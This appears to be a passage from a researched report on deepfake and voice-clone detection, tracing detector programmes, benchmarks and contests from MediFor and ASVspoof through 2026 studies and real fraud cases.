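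GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI* reports how the programme's manager, Matt Turek, described the plan. MediFor would look for inconsistencies at three levels:

- **Digital:** whether the pixels are consistent with one another. A pasted-in region may have different sensor noise from the rest of the picture, for example.
- **Physical:** whether the scene obeys the laws of physics. Turek's example was a boat whose wake does not match its movement.
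- **Semantic:** whether the picture conflicts with other things known to be true. MediFor researchers trained a network to estimate temperature and humidity from an image's pixels, and an estimate that clashed with the weather records for the claimed time and place would be suspicious.

The platform would combine the evidence into one integrity score. A forger might get the pixels right and still get the shadows or the weather wrong.

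DARPA's early start was partly luck, because MediFor was already working on manipulated media in general when deepfakes appeared. TechSpot, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reported in August 2018 that the project had begun as an effort to automate existing forensic tools and had since shifted to AI-made forgeries.

MediFor's work reached researchers first. It paid for university teams, one of which drew on seven universities, according to Purdue University's *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics*. Turek had hoped that internet platforms would eventually flag fakes automatically. Instead, a second programme, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), took over in 2020 and ran until September 2024. DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) describes the results of the two programmes as a set of analytical tools, many of them open source, which the agency was passing to the US government and helping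 industry to commercialise. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* covers a contract for that purpose in 2025, nine years after MediFor began, and mentions browser extensions and phone apps for ordinary people only as possible parts of the work.

### The blink test

In June 2018, five months after FakeApp was released, MediFor produced one of the first detectors aimed specifically at deepfakes. Li, Chang and Lyu (2018), in *In Ictu Oculi*, noticed that the faces in these videos rarely blinked, whereas a person at rest blinks about 17 times a minute. Lyu explained in an article carried by Inkstick that photographers don't usually publish pictures of people with their eyes shut, so a generator trained on photographs from the internet has few closed eyes to learn from.

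The detector crops each frame to the eyes, and a neural network classifies them as open or closed, taking the preceding frames into account. The video is suspect if the person blinks much less than normal.

The evidence for it was thin. The network achieved an AUC of 0.99 at telling open eyes from closed ones, on ten test videos. The researchers also made 49 deepfakes, but reported only "promising performance" at telling fake videos from real ones. Their illustrated example was a fake that went six seconds without a blink, which is within the 2 to 10 seconds they gave as the usual interval. They also noted that people blink less while reading, and that many politicians on camera are probably reading.

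University at Albany's *Exposing Fake Videos* (2018), the press release for the paper, warned that sophisticated forgers could create realistic blinking to evade detection. A year later Lyu wrote in The Conversation that the latest deepfakes had adapted. By then his group looked for fakes by comparing the direction of the nose with that of the whole head, because the software of the time pasted a flat image of a face onto a head that turned in three dimensions.

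Other cues have since stopped working too. Schneier on Security's *Another Move in the Deepfake Creation/Detection Arms Race* (2025) reports research showing that good deepfakes now carry over the heartbeat of the person in the original video. In a University at Buffalo article (2026), Lyu says that flicker and warping around the eyes and jaw no longer give fakes away as they used to.

### How forgers train a cue away

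The simplest way to defeat the blink test is to add pictures of closed eyes to the training data, so that the decoder learns to draw them. The forger doesn't need a copy of the detector to do this.

A forger who has a copy of a detector can train against it directly, which is how GANs work. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator alongside a discriminator, a network that estimates how likely it is that a picture came from the real training data. The discriminator is in effect a detector. As it improves, training adjusts the generator to make the discriminator err more often. They showed that if both networks could compute any function, the contest would have one solution, in which the generator's output matches the real data and the discriminator outputs ½ for every picture. The discriminator's AUC would then be 0.5, the same as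 guessing.

To use a published detector like this, the forger adds a term to the error that the face-swap software is trying to reduce:

total error = mismatch with the original face + *w* × the detector's fake score,

where *w* is the weight that the forger puts on escaping detection. Suppose the detector gives a swapped face a fake score of 0.9. The software calculates which small changes to the decoder would lower that number, makes them, and repeats the process thousands of times. Knight (2018), in *US Dept of Defense Created Tool To Catch Deep Fakes*, identified this as a key problem for the first MediFor tools in the summer they appeared.

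This point can be overstated. Real networks fall short of the ideal ones in the proof, and a fake that beats one detector may still fail another that relies on a different cue. Most FakeApp users surely never trained against a detector, but they didn't have to, because once a developer fixes the blinking, everyone who downloads the next version gets the improvement.

DARPA acknowledges on its *SemaFor* page that forgers can often fool statistical detectors with limited extra resources. It chose to look instead for errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings, reasoning that a forger has to get every detail right while the defender needs to find only one mistake. The defender has this advantage only while generators keep making such mistakes.

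### FaceForensics++

Rössler and colleagues had neural networks learn the cues from examples. Two of the team had worked on Face2Face, and DARPA provided some of the funding. They altered 1,000 YouTube videos with Face2Face, an older graphics-based face swapper, and a public version of the deepfakes code, producing more than 1.5 million fake images. They trained several detectors on 720 of the videos and tested them on another 140. They also asked 143 people, mostly computer science students, to judge still images from the test set.

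| Video compression | Best neural network | Hand-designed forensic features | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.6% | 72% |
| Light | 97.5% | 70.8% | 71% |
| Heavy | 85.5% | 56.4% | 61% |

People had at most six seconds to look at each image. Half the images were fake, so guessing would have scored 50%.

The second column shows why the older forensic methods were poorly suited to social media. They worked almost perfectly on uncompressed video, but compression wipes out the faint statistical traces they depend on, and platforms compress nearly everything. Compression affected the neural network much less.

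The network's accuracy fell to 78% on 700 new images that the researchers had resized and compressed in ways it had not trained on, and it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the real images. The fakes in this test still came from the three programs it had trained on.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In September 2019 Facebook, Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities announced a public contest to detect deepfakes, with $1 million in prizes. Facebook paid 3,426 actors to be filmed and have their faces altered. The finished dataset had 128,154 clips featuring 960 of them, including 104,500 fakes made by eight methods. The contest ran from December 2019 to March 2020 and drew 35,109 models from 2,114 participants, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020).

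Entrants could check their progress against a public test of 4,000 clips, on which the best model was right 82.56% of the time. The organisers then ran the entries on 10,000 hidden clips, half of them found on the internet. The winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18%. Half the clips in each test were fake, so guessing would have scored 50%.

The 83% and 65% figures belong to different models, though people often describe them as one detector's fall. Seferbekov's model had ranked only fourth on the public test, and the other four prizewinners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th, so a high place on the public leaderboard did not reliably predict performance on unfamiliar videos.

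Dolhansky and colleagues scored the two halves of the hidden test separately, using log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and guessing "50% likely to be fake" every time gives 0.69. Seferbekov's model, the best in the contest, scored 0.20 on new clips of Facebook's actors. On the clips from the internet, which mattered more, it scored 0.66, only slightly better than guessing 50% every time.

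The detector was still good at picking out the most obvious fakes. When its cut-off was set to catch one in ten of the fakes from the internet, 98% of its alarms were right. When it was set to catch nine in ten, only 54% were right, compared with about half if it had flagged every clip. A fact-checker could have used the first setting, but no platform could have used the second to remove videos automatically. Dolhansky and colleagues thought that fewer than one in a million videos in real traffic might be deepfakes. At one in a million, even a detector that caught every fake and wrongly flagged only 1% of real videos would be right in about one alarm out of 10,000.

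None of the top entries used the older forensic methods, such as sensor-noise analysis, that MediFor had started by automating. Meta called detection "still very much an unsolved problem" and suggested looking beyond the pixels to context and provenance.

### Who had a detector by the end of 2020

Facebook was already running a deepfake detector when the results of the DeepFake Detection Challenge came out, and its technology chief said it would use them to improve the detector, VentureBeat reported. IQT Labs, part of an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, planned to build top entries into a platform called FakeFinder, according to Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias in *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II*. Some journalists also had a detector. In October 2020, a team of detector researchers wrote in Snopes' *Researchers Are Preparing for the Coming Wave of Deepfake Propaganda*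 that everyone should ideally have such a tool, but that researchers first had to improve the tools and protect them against hackers. The team had settled on working with journalists. They pointed out that anybody could get the software for making deepfakes.

| Stage | Face-swap generators | Detectors | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | November 2017 | 2007 or earlier (edited video); June 2018 (deepfakes) | −10 years or +7 months |
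| Tool for non-experts | January 2018 | after October 2020 | more than 2½ years |
| Wide deployment | by May 2020 | by June 2020, inside Facebook | unclear |
| Proven performance in the field | 2018 | not by the end of 2020 | more than 2 years |

The generator dates are for deepfakes made with neural networks. Counting from the graphics-based face swap of 2011 would make the lags in the first row longer. MediFor has no row of its own because starting a research programme does not mean having a method that works. In the second row, some small service may have let the public upload videos for checking before October 2020, but MediFor, the contest and the Snopes team had not produced one for general use. Even in 2026, Lyu called his laboratory's DeepFake-o-Meter "currently the only open-source free platform for ordinary users".

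The third row is the most favourable to the defence. Billions of people used Facebook, so a detector running there counts as widely deployed, and it was running at about the time face-swapping apps had spread to phones. But users could not run it on a video they doubted, and the contest results give little reason to think it caught most fakes.

Defences would have come first only if a working detector had existed by January 2018, when FakeApp came out. MediFor had been running for more than a year by then, but the blink test did not appear until five months later.

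## Detectors tested on the generators of 2024 to 2026

The winner of the 2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge did only slightly better than guessing on clips from the internet. Generators have since gone from swapping faces to producing whole scenes from a typed description. Many newer detectors have an AUC above 0.95 on test sets their developers chose, but it often falls to between 0.4 and 0.65 when other researchers test them on recent fakes.

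How much this gap matters depends on whether it is a delay or a lasting deficit. If it is a delay, retraining detectors on new fakes can close it, and faster retraining would be worth funding. If it is a lasting deficit, detection is the kind of case Bostrom warned about, in which protection is much harder to build than the thing it protects against.

### Why detectors miss new fakes

A detector learns whatever separates the fakes in its training data from the real pictures. GANs build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers in several steps, which leaves a faint, regular pattern in the pixels. A detector trained on GAN pictures can become very good at finding that pattern, but it learns little about what makes a photograph real. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it bit by bit, overtook GANs in about 2022 and leave different traces. The GAN-trained detector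 doesn't find its pattern in a diffusion picture, so it classifies the picture as real.

Some detectors learn differences between real and fake images that have nothing to do with generators. If the photographs in a training set come from websites that compress them, and the fakes come straight from the generator, the detector may learn to recognise compression. It will then pass a fake as real once a social media site has compressed it. Miyachi and Uys (2026) note in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* that later analysis found shortcuts of this kind in GenImage, a test set with millions of images.

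A detector's cut-off also goes out of date. Suppose a detector gives old fakes scores of around 0.9 and photographs scores of around 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates them almost perfectly. If a new generator's pictures score around 0.15, the detector still ranks them slightly above photographs on average, but at 0.5 it catches almost none of them. Its false-alarm rate still looks excellent, because it flags almost no photographs either. To catch half of the new fakes, the user would have to lower the cut-off to 0.15, which would also flag many real photographs.

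von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, measured this effect with eleven published detectors, their own variant of one of these, and 9,115 smartphone photographs from the web (one very slow detector got only 738). They set each cut-off where the detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real pictures. When they chose it using old GAN pictures, a detector called UnivFD wrongly flagged 0.2% of the phone photographs. When they chose it in the same way using images from a 2026 detection competition, UnivFD flagged 39.1% of the same photographs. Across the twelve detectors, the false-alarm rate with the newer cut-off ranged from 17% to 91%.

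Those rates are partly due to how the cut-off was chosen. On the competition images, no detector had an AUC above 0.624, and five were clearly below 0.5. A detector with an AUC of about 0.6 gets roughly four in ten images wrong at the cut-off where its two error rates are equal, whatever kind of camera took the photographs. A newsroom would choose a stricter cut-off, but with false alarms held to 5% of the competition's real images, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the fakes.

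The study was meant to check whether the AI processing in modern phones makes real photographs look synthetic. Hardly any of the photographs came from phones released after 2020, so the study could not show whether newer phones cause additional false alarms.

### Fakes from social media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of material that people found suspicious during 2024. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used at first by journalists and fact-checkers and later by the public. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven labellers sorted the items into real and fake, mostly by tracing them to their original sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and discarded any they could not classify.

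The researchers then ran three openly available detectors for each medium. The average AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the test sets in the detectors' original papers. GenConViT, the best video detector, fell from 0.96 to 0.63. The team also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies, and retrained the open detectors on 60% of the new collection before testing them on the rest.

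| Medium | Best open detector, AUC | Best open detector after retraining, AUC | Best commercial detector, AUC | Best commercial detector, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Images | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Audio | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 89% |

The audio figures flatter the commercial detectors, because the labellers had sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide whether a recording was fake.

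None of the commercial models reached 90% accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues take as a minimum for human forensic analysts. They inferred that figure from their own labellers, who disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items, and did not test any analysts against known answers. The labellers could also search for a picture's original or watch the full speech a clip came from, whereas a detector has only the file. The comparison is a good reason for a newsroom to keep its fact-checkers, but it doesn't show that they are better than detectors at spotting fakes from the file alone.

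Retraining made the video and audio detectors much more accurate. It brought GenConViT's accuracy to 75%, close to the best commercial model, which suggests that the companies' advantage lies mostly in their training data. Before retraining, two of the video detectors were on average 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, and retraining reduced the difference to 5%. But the retrained detectors were still 17% less accurate when only some of the faces in a video were fake, and 35% less accurate when the forger had altered something other than a face. Most video detectors are designed on the assumption that a fake video is fake throughout and that the fakery is in the face, and a few more training examples don't correct for this.

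Users and websites also add overlays, such as comments, to fakes on social media. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepFake-MIX, a collection that includes clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. All eight detectors tested on the social media clips did worse than on their usual benchmarks. One of them, LAA-Net, fell from 99% accuracy to 69%. In a separate test of overlays, a detector trained on FaceForensics++ fell from 80% accuracy on its original test videos to 49% when viewers' comments scrolled across the picture, as they do on some Chinese sites. Adding overlays to the training data improved accuracy on real clips by about 5%.

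### Generated videos of wars and disasters

To cause a panic, a forger can have a generator turn a genuine photograph of a flood or an explosion into a video. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test called RA-Bench around this method. They took 1,830 short clips of real events, such as storms, battles and accidents, and gave nine recent video generators the first frame of each clip and a description of the scene. The generators produced 16,056 fake continuations, though some companies' safety filters refused part of the requests. The researchers then encoded the real and fake clips in the same way so that detectors could not tell them apart by file format.

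Seven conventional detectors had scored AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on earlier public tests. On RA-Bench, their average AUC was 0.439 to 0.573, depending on the generator. With false alarms limited to 5%, they caught on average 3% to 7.5% of the fakes, compared with the 5% that flagging clips at random would have caught.

An AUC well below 0.5 means that the detector usually rates real clips as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes. In principle, someone could reverse its scores, but they would need to know when to do so. A detector called D3 averaged 0.54 on the four open-source generators and 0.35 on the five commercial ones, so reversing its scores would help with the commercial generators and hurt with the open-source ones. A newsroom that receives an anonymous clip doesn't know which kind of generator might have made it.

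General-purpose AI models that accept video did somewhat better. The best of the ten tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about 63% accurate with real and fake clips weighted equally. Google has since released a stronger model, which may do better. Human reviewers recognised 69% of the videos from open-source generators as synthetic, but 53% of those from commercial generators and 41% of those from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

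Liang and colleagues also simulated what happens to a video as people share it. AI models specially trained to recognise generated video caught an average of 46% of fakes before the simulated sharing and 1.4% after it. So detectors may work best on the first upload and catch very few of the copies that most people see.

### Commercial detectors by name

Contracts prevented Chandra and colleagues from saying which company's model had which score. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) named the companies in *VendorBench-100*. They picked 100 images for their difficulty, 79 fake and 21 real, and ran 36 models on all of them. The fakes included face swaps, stills from AI video and real photographs with a small AI edit. Five of the models were commercial detectors, seven were general-purpose AI models and 24 were free detectors.

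One commercial detector, Neural Defend, did far better than the others, with an AUC of 0.979. It caught 77 of the 78 fakes for which it gave a result and wrongly flagged three of the 21 real pictures. This is good evidence that a commercial detector can catch difficult modern fakes, but 21 real pictures are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 36%.

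Two other companies' detectors were good at scoring fakes above real photographs, but their cut-offs were too high. Hive had an AUC of 0.90 and TruthScan 0.92, yet at a cut-off of 0.5 they caught only 30% and 35% of the fakes, with no false alarms. A customer could get much better results by lowering the cut-off, but would need enough recent fakes and real photographs to find the right one. Accuracy is a misleading measure on this set, because a program that calls every picture fake is right 79% of the time, more often than most of the 36 models.

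### Misleading posts on X

The tests so far measured each detector at one point in time, but *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) followed detection over three years. It used Community Notes, where users of X (formerly Twitter) write corrections to misleading posts and vote on whether each correction is helpful. Its dataset, CONVEX, pairs about 152,000 notes with the posts they correct. A set of keywords and an AI model sorted the posts into three kinds. In a hand-checked sample of 600, 87% to 95% of the labels were right, depending on the category.

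| Kind of misleading post | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Real, but with a false caption or context | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited by other means | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

Most visual misinformation on X is made without a generator, so even a perfect detector of AI images would have flagged only about one in six of the misleading image posts. But the AI share has been growing, with jumps that often followed the release of a popular generator. AI images were about 1.6 times as common among the most viral image posts as among image posts in general.

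Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialised detectors and three general-purpose AI models on all 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of real but miscaptioned images, matched by year. The table shows the results for four of the six.

| Model | Fakes caught, early 2023 | Fakes caught, late 2025 | False-alarm rate, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 75% | 39% | 31% |
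| B-Free (specialised) | 71% | 42% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 (general-purpose) | 82% | 62% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general-purpose) | 61% | 46% | 21% |

The false-alarm rates hardly changed over the three years, as one would expect if detectors recognise the traces of old generators and classify everything else as real. Such detectors would miss new fakes but would not flag more real photographs than before.

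OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the lowest false-alarm rate of the six models, at 15%, and caught 55% of the fakes. If one image in 100 were fake, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. The true catch rates may be lower, because CONVEX omits AI images that fooled everyone on X and so never received a note.

The note-writers were a fairly good but slow defence. Voters reached agreement about a note on 36% of the posts with AI video, compared with about 30% for other misleading videos, and they rated 81% of the notes about AI video as helpful. But the typical AI video was up for more than 11 hours before anyone wrote a note about it.

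### How far retraining closes the gap

Testing a finished detector on newer fakes can show a gap, but not whether the gap would last. To find that out, researchers have to retrain the detector as each generator comes out and test it on the next one.

In *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2023), Epstein, Jain and colleagues trained and tested a detector at Adobe using about 570,000 images from 14 generators released between June 2020 and March 2023. They added the generators to the training data one at a time, in order of release. Each time they added a generator, the detector's AUC on new images from it rose to 1.00, so none of the 14 made images that were undetectable in principle. Once the detector had trained on five generators, it often had an AUC of 0.98 or more on the next one before seeing any of its images.

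The cut-off for labelling a picture fake was less reliable. At one point the detector scored every picture from GLIDE, a generator it had not trained on, as more likely to be fake than any real picture. That is a perfect AUC, but only 15% of the GLIDE pictures scored above the cut-off. Adobe's own Firefly, the last generator in the series, was still fairly hard to catch for a detector trained on the other thirteen.

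Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025), in *AI-GenBench*, extended the idea to 36 generators released from 2017 to August 2024. They divided the generators, in order of release, into nine groups of four and tested each version of a detector on the group following those it had trained on. They also compressed, resized and cropped the test pictures to imitate sharing online. The two best detectors had average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.94 on the next group. Scores dropped most on the group that included Stable Diffusion, which worked differently from most earlier generators.

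All this retraining took little computation. The most demanding detector completed all nine rounds in 26 hours on a single graphics card. The slow part is finding out about new generators and collecting enough of their output.

BitMind, a company that sells a detector, tries to shorten that step. It draws on an open competition that pays some participants to supply fakes from current generators and others to build detectors that catch them. New fakes enter the competition within hours. Miyachi and Uys, of BitMind, compared successive versions of its detector on media from generators that the oldest version had never trained on. The AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The newer versions may well have trained on some of those generators, which is the purpose of continuous updating.

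BitMind's April 2026 detector also had an AUC of 0.822 on the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, slightly above that of the best commercial model of December 2024. But the detector was newer than the fakes, and by BitMind's own figures it still caught only 24% of them when false alarms were limited to 1%.

The most optimistic result comes from FOX, a detector that Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) present in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*. They took DINOv3, a large network that had learned general features of images without labels, and adjusted it only lightly to recognise fakes. They reasoned that heavy training makes a detector memorise the traces of particular generators. FOX had an average AUC of 0.974 on 14 generators that were not in its training data. If this result also holds for pictures from social media, detectors may need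 retraining less often.

There is some reason for caution about all scores of this kind. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a very simple classifier on the output of an unmodified general-purpose video network, using fakes from one generator. On a large benchmark with 31 generators, it had an average AUC of 0.885, almost as high as the best specialised detector's 0.898. Either general features are enough to catch most fakes, or the benchmark's fakes are easy to detect. The second explanation is probably at least partly true, because most of the high earlier scores of the detectors that failed on RA-Bench came from this same benchmark.

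For images, most of the gap looks like a delay. Detectors that had trained on everything released so far usually ranked the next generator's pictures well, and they caught up fully once they had samples from it. For video, there is less evidence and detectors start out worse. The delay can still do lasting harm, because it begins again with each new type of generator and a forger can always choose the newest one. A detector's performance in its worst month may therefore matter more than its average. Even the detectors that averaged 0.92 and 0.94 in AI-GenBench classified only 85% of the pictures correctly.

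### A theoretical limit, and a way around it

Retraining a detector works only while generated media still differ from real media. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can perform as that difference shrinks. The paper is about text, but the proof also applies to images, video and speech.

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV), which measures how much real and synthetic content differ. Any yes-or-no test gives a yes for some share of synthetic items and some share of real items. TV is the largest difference between those shares that any possible test can achieve. It is 0 if synthetic content is statistically identical to real content, and 1 if some test separates them perfectly.

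A detector with a cut-off is one of these tests, so the share of fakes it catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, no detector can catch more than 25% of the fakes. AUC is the average share of fakes caught over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. Averaging the highest share possible at each rate, which is the false-alarm rate plus TV but never more than 1, gives

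AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With a TV of 0.2, the AUC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. With a TV of 0, the maximum is 0.5, which matches the earlier result for a perfect GAN.

The mathematics is not in dispute, but it says nothing about how small TV actually is. The formula can be turned round to find out:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)).

If any detector has an AUC of 0.93 on a set of pictures, then TV for that set is at least 0.63. So the theoretical limit doesn't explain why older detectors do so badly on new image generators, at least those up to 2024, because retrained detectors found differences between real and generated pictures. The main doubt is whether some of those differences came from how researchers assembled their test sets. If so, TV on social media would be smaller.

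Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can judge many items from the same source together. Unless the total variation distance (TV) between real and synthetic items is exactly zero, enough samples will reveal whether the source is synthetic. Suppose a faint trace appears in 60% of a generator's pictures and 40% of real photographs, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.2. A detector that looks for the trace in a single picture has an AUC of 0.60. If it counts the traces in ten pictures from the same source, the AUC is 0.81, and with a hundred pictures it is 0.998. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it.

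This reply depends on having many samples that are reasonably independent and all of one kind. An account that posts a hundred AI pictures provides them, and a long text might too. A video has hundreds of frames, but neighbouring frames are so alike that they add little new evidence. Mixing a few fakes into a stream of real photographs also weakens the method. If generators get close to the limit, platforms should still be able to find accounts that publish synthetic media in bulk, but they would first lose the ability to check a single clip from its content alone, such as a stranger's video of an explosion posted an hour ago.

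## Voice cloning and the detection of fake speech

Researchers began organising against fake speech before anyone could clone a voice convincingly. They held a special session on it at a speech conference in 2013, according to *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), and ran the first ASVspoof challenge, a public contest for detectors, in 2015. DeepMind's WaveNet, a neural network that made synthetic speech sound far more natural, followed in 2016.

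The contest is named after automatic speaker verification (ASV), software that checks a caller's identity by voice. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) lists internet and mobile banking as a common use. Synthetic speech could already fool this software. Fakes from the 2015 contest raised a good verification system's error rate from about 2% to 36% for men's voices and 40% for women's.

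In *ASVspoof 2015*, Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015) argued that a lack of common standards was holding back defences, because teams could not compare their results. The ASVspoof challenge gave every team the same recordings, rules and measure of success.

### How software clones a voice from a short sample

One program in the 2015 contest could imitate a new speaker from 20 recorded sentences. In 2017 Lyrebird, a Canadian start-up, demonstrated voice clones made from a minute of speech. Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which needed only three seconds, in January 2023. They did not release it, but that same month ElevenLabs opened a cheap cloning service to the public.

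A typical cloning system works in four steps.

1. The developer trains a neural network on recordings of thousands of people, with transcripts. The network learns how text becomes sound, and how one voice differs from another.
2. The user supplies a few seconds of the target's speech. An encoder turns it into a list of numbers that describes the voice.
3. The user types a sentence. From the text and the list of numbers, the network predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment.
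4. Another program, called a vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound.

The face-swap software of 2018 needed about a day of training for each new pair of people. With this kind of voice cloning, the developer does the slow training once, and each new victim takes only seconds. VALL-E treated the voice sample as the beginning of a recording and predicted how it would continue if the speaker read out the new text. Voice conversion starts from the forger's own speech instead of text, keeps the words and changes the voice.

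### What detectors listen for

Early detectors relied on traces of the shortcuts that generators used. Many vocoders simplified phase, the way a sound's component waves line up in time, because people barely hear it, and a detector could check for that. Some synthesisers produced pitch that was too smooth. Others joined snippets of recorded speech, which left small jumps in pitch at the joins. Converted voices also tended to vary less from moment to moment than natural ones.

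Developers can remove such flaws, as with blinking in face-swap videos. The best recent detectors therefore use a large network that first learned general features of speech from huge numbers of ordinary recordings and was then trained on labelled real and fake clips.

ASVspoof has usually reported a detector's equal error rate. This is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of fake recordings the detector accepts equals the share of real recordings it rejects, and random guessing gives 50%.

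### Results from 2015 to 2026

| Contest | Test | Best equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2015 | Clean recordings | 1.21% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | Speech sent over telephone networks | 1.32% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | Compressed audio, as on social media | 15.63% |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Only the supplied training data allowed | 8.61% |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Outside training data allowed | 2.59% |
| RADAR 2026 | Recent generators, with noise and compression | 5.10% |

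The 2017 ASVspoof contest covered replayed recordings instead of synthetic speech. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *ASVspoof 2019* that the 2019 contest was the first to include fakes from neural networks, and that all 62 teams beat the organisers' two detectors.

The organisers kept making the test harder, so the figures don't form a trend, but they do show that detectors repeatedly did worse on unfamiliar material. In 2015 the winner's average error rate was 0.4% on the five generators it had trained on and 2% on five new ones. The runner-up's rates were 0.008% and 3.9%.

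The 1.32% for telephone speech, from *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), may be less reassuring for banks than it looks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in a longer paper also called *ASVspoof 2021*, found that detectors had been relying partly on silence. The real recordings had long silences at the start or end, which text-to-speech programs left out, so a forger could defeat this cue by adding a pause. When the organisers removed the silences, the top detectors did much worse.

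On compressed audio, the best team had an error rate below 1% on the practice set, but no team got below 15% in the final test. Unfamiliar recordings of real speech caused much of the difficulty. The winning detector's error rate was only 0.6% when it had to tell new fakes from a familiar kind of real recording, but 23% when the real recordings came from one unfamiliar collection. At a bank, such errors would make honest customers fail the check because of an unusual microphone.

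For ASVspoof 5, the organisers replaced studio recordings with speech that nearly 2,000 volunteers had recorded on their own equipment. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado et al., 2024), the contest's first report, gives error rates of 29% and 36% for two detectors that had done well in earlier years. For teams that used only the supplied data, MaryTTS, an old program that joins snippets of speech, was harder to detect than some modern cloning systems, even though a version of it had been in the 2015 contest.

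Despite its 2.59% error rate, the winning detector would have accepted every fake at the cut-off that the organisers had set in advance, because its scores were on the wrong scale. A simple conversion largely fixes this, but a bank would have to know to apply it. Wang and colleagues later tested four of the top five detectors on five other collections, including internet clips of politicians and celebrities. The detectors' error rates had been 3% to 4% on ASVspoof 5 data, but were above 10% in 19 of the 20 new tests.

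The newest contest, described in *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested detectors on 102,726 clips in four languages, with fakes from ten generators, including ElevenLabs and OpenAI products. A detector trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data had an error rate of 42.6%, not far from guessing, while the best entry's was 5.1%. Detectors can therefore work well against current generators if someone keeps them up to date. However, the noise and compression were simulated, and the clips from commercial generators used stock voices, not clones of particular people.

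None of these contests tested detectors on real calls. The closest to a field test is still Deepfake-Eval-2024, in which the best commercial audio detector was 89% accurate on suspicious recordings from the internet. People are not a good substitute for detectors, since they recognise current synthetic speech as fake about 69% of the time, according to a study cited in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a detection company's report on its own product.

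### The Biden robocall and the Arup fraud

On 21 January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a recorded call in which a voice like President Biden's urged them not to vote in the state's presidential primary two days later. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had commissioned the recording, and a magician had made it with ElevenLabs' software. Pindrop, a detection company that has supported ASVspoof, correctly traced the voice to ElevenLabs within days, but voters had already received the calls.

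That same month, a worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer. The worker suspected a scam until joining a video meeting where everyone else, including the officer and several colleagues, was a deepfake. The worker then made 15 transfers totalling about $25 million.

Neither forger had to get past a voice log-in system, but cloned voices can do that too. In February 2023 a VICE reporter used an ElevenLabs clone of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account. However, a detector is much easier to use in a log-in system. Suppose a bank takes 10,000 calls, ten of them fake, and uses a detector with an error rate of 2.59%. It would probably miss at most one fake, and would wrongly flag about 259 honest customers. Only one alarm in 28 would be right, but the bank could ask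 everyone it flagged a security question.

A grandmother who hears what sounds like her grandson crying on the telephone has no detector to check the voice. Her phone company could run one only by analysing everybody's conversations, and false alarms would then interrupt many genuine calls. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out another obstacle, which is that most detectors are designed to analyse a complete recording, whereas speech in a call arrives bit by bit.

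The ASVspoof organisers noticed that the threat had widened. They added the test on social media audio in 2021 and by 2024 listed telephone fraud among the uses they had in mind. This gave researchers a reason to build more general detectors, but it didn't get those detectors installed on phones.

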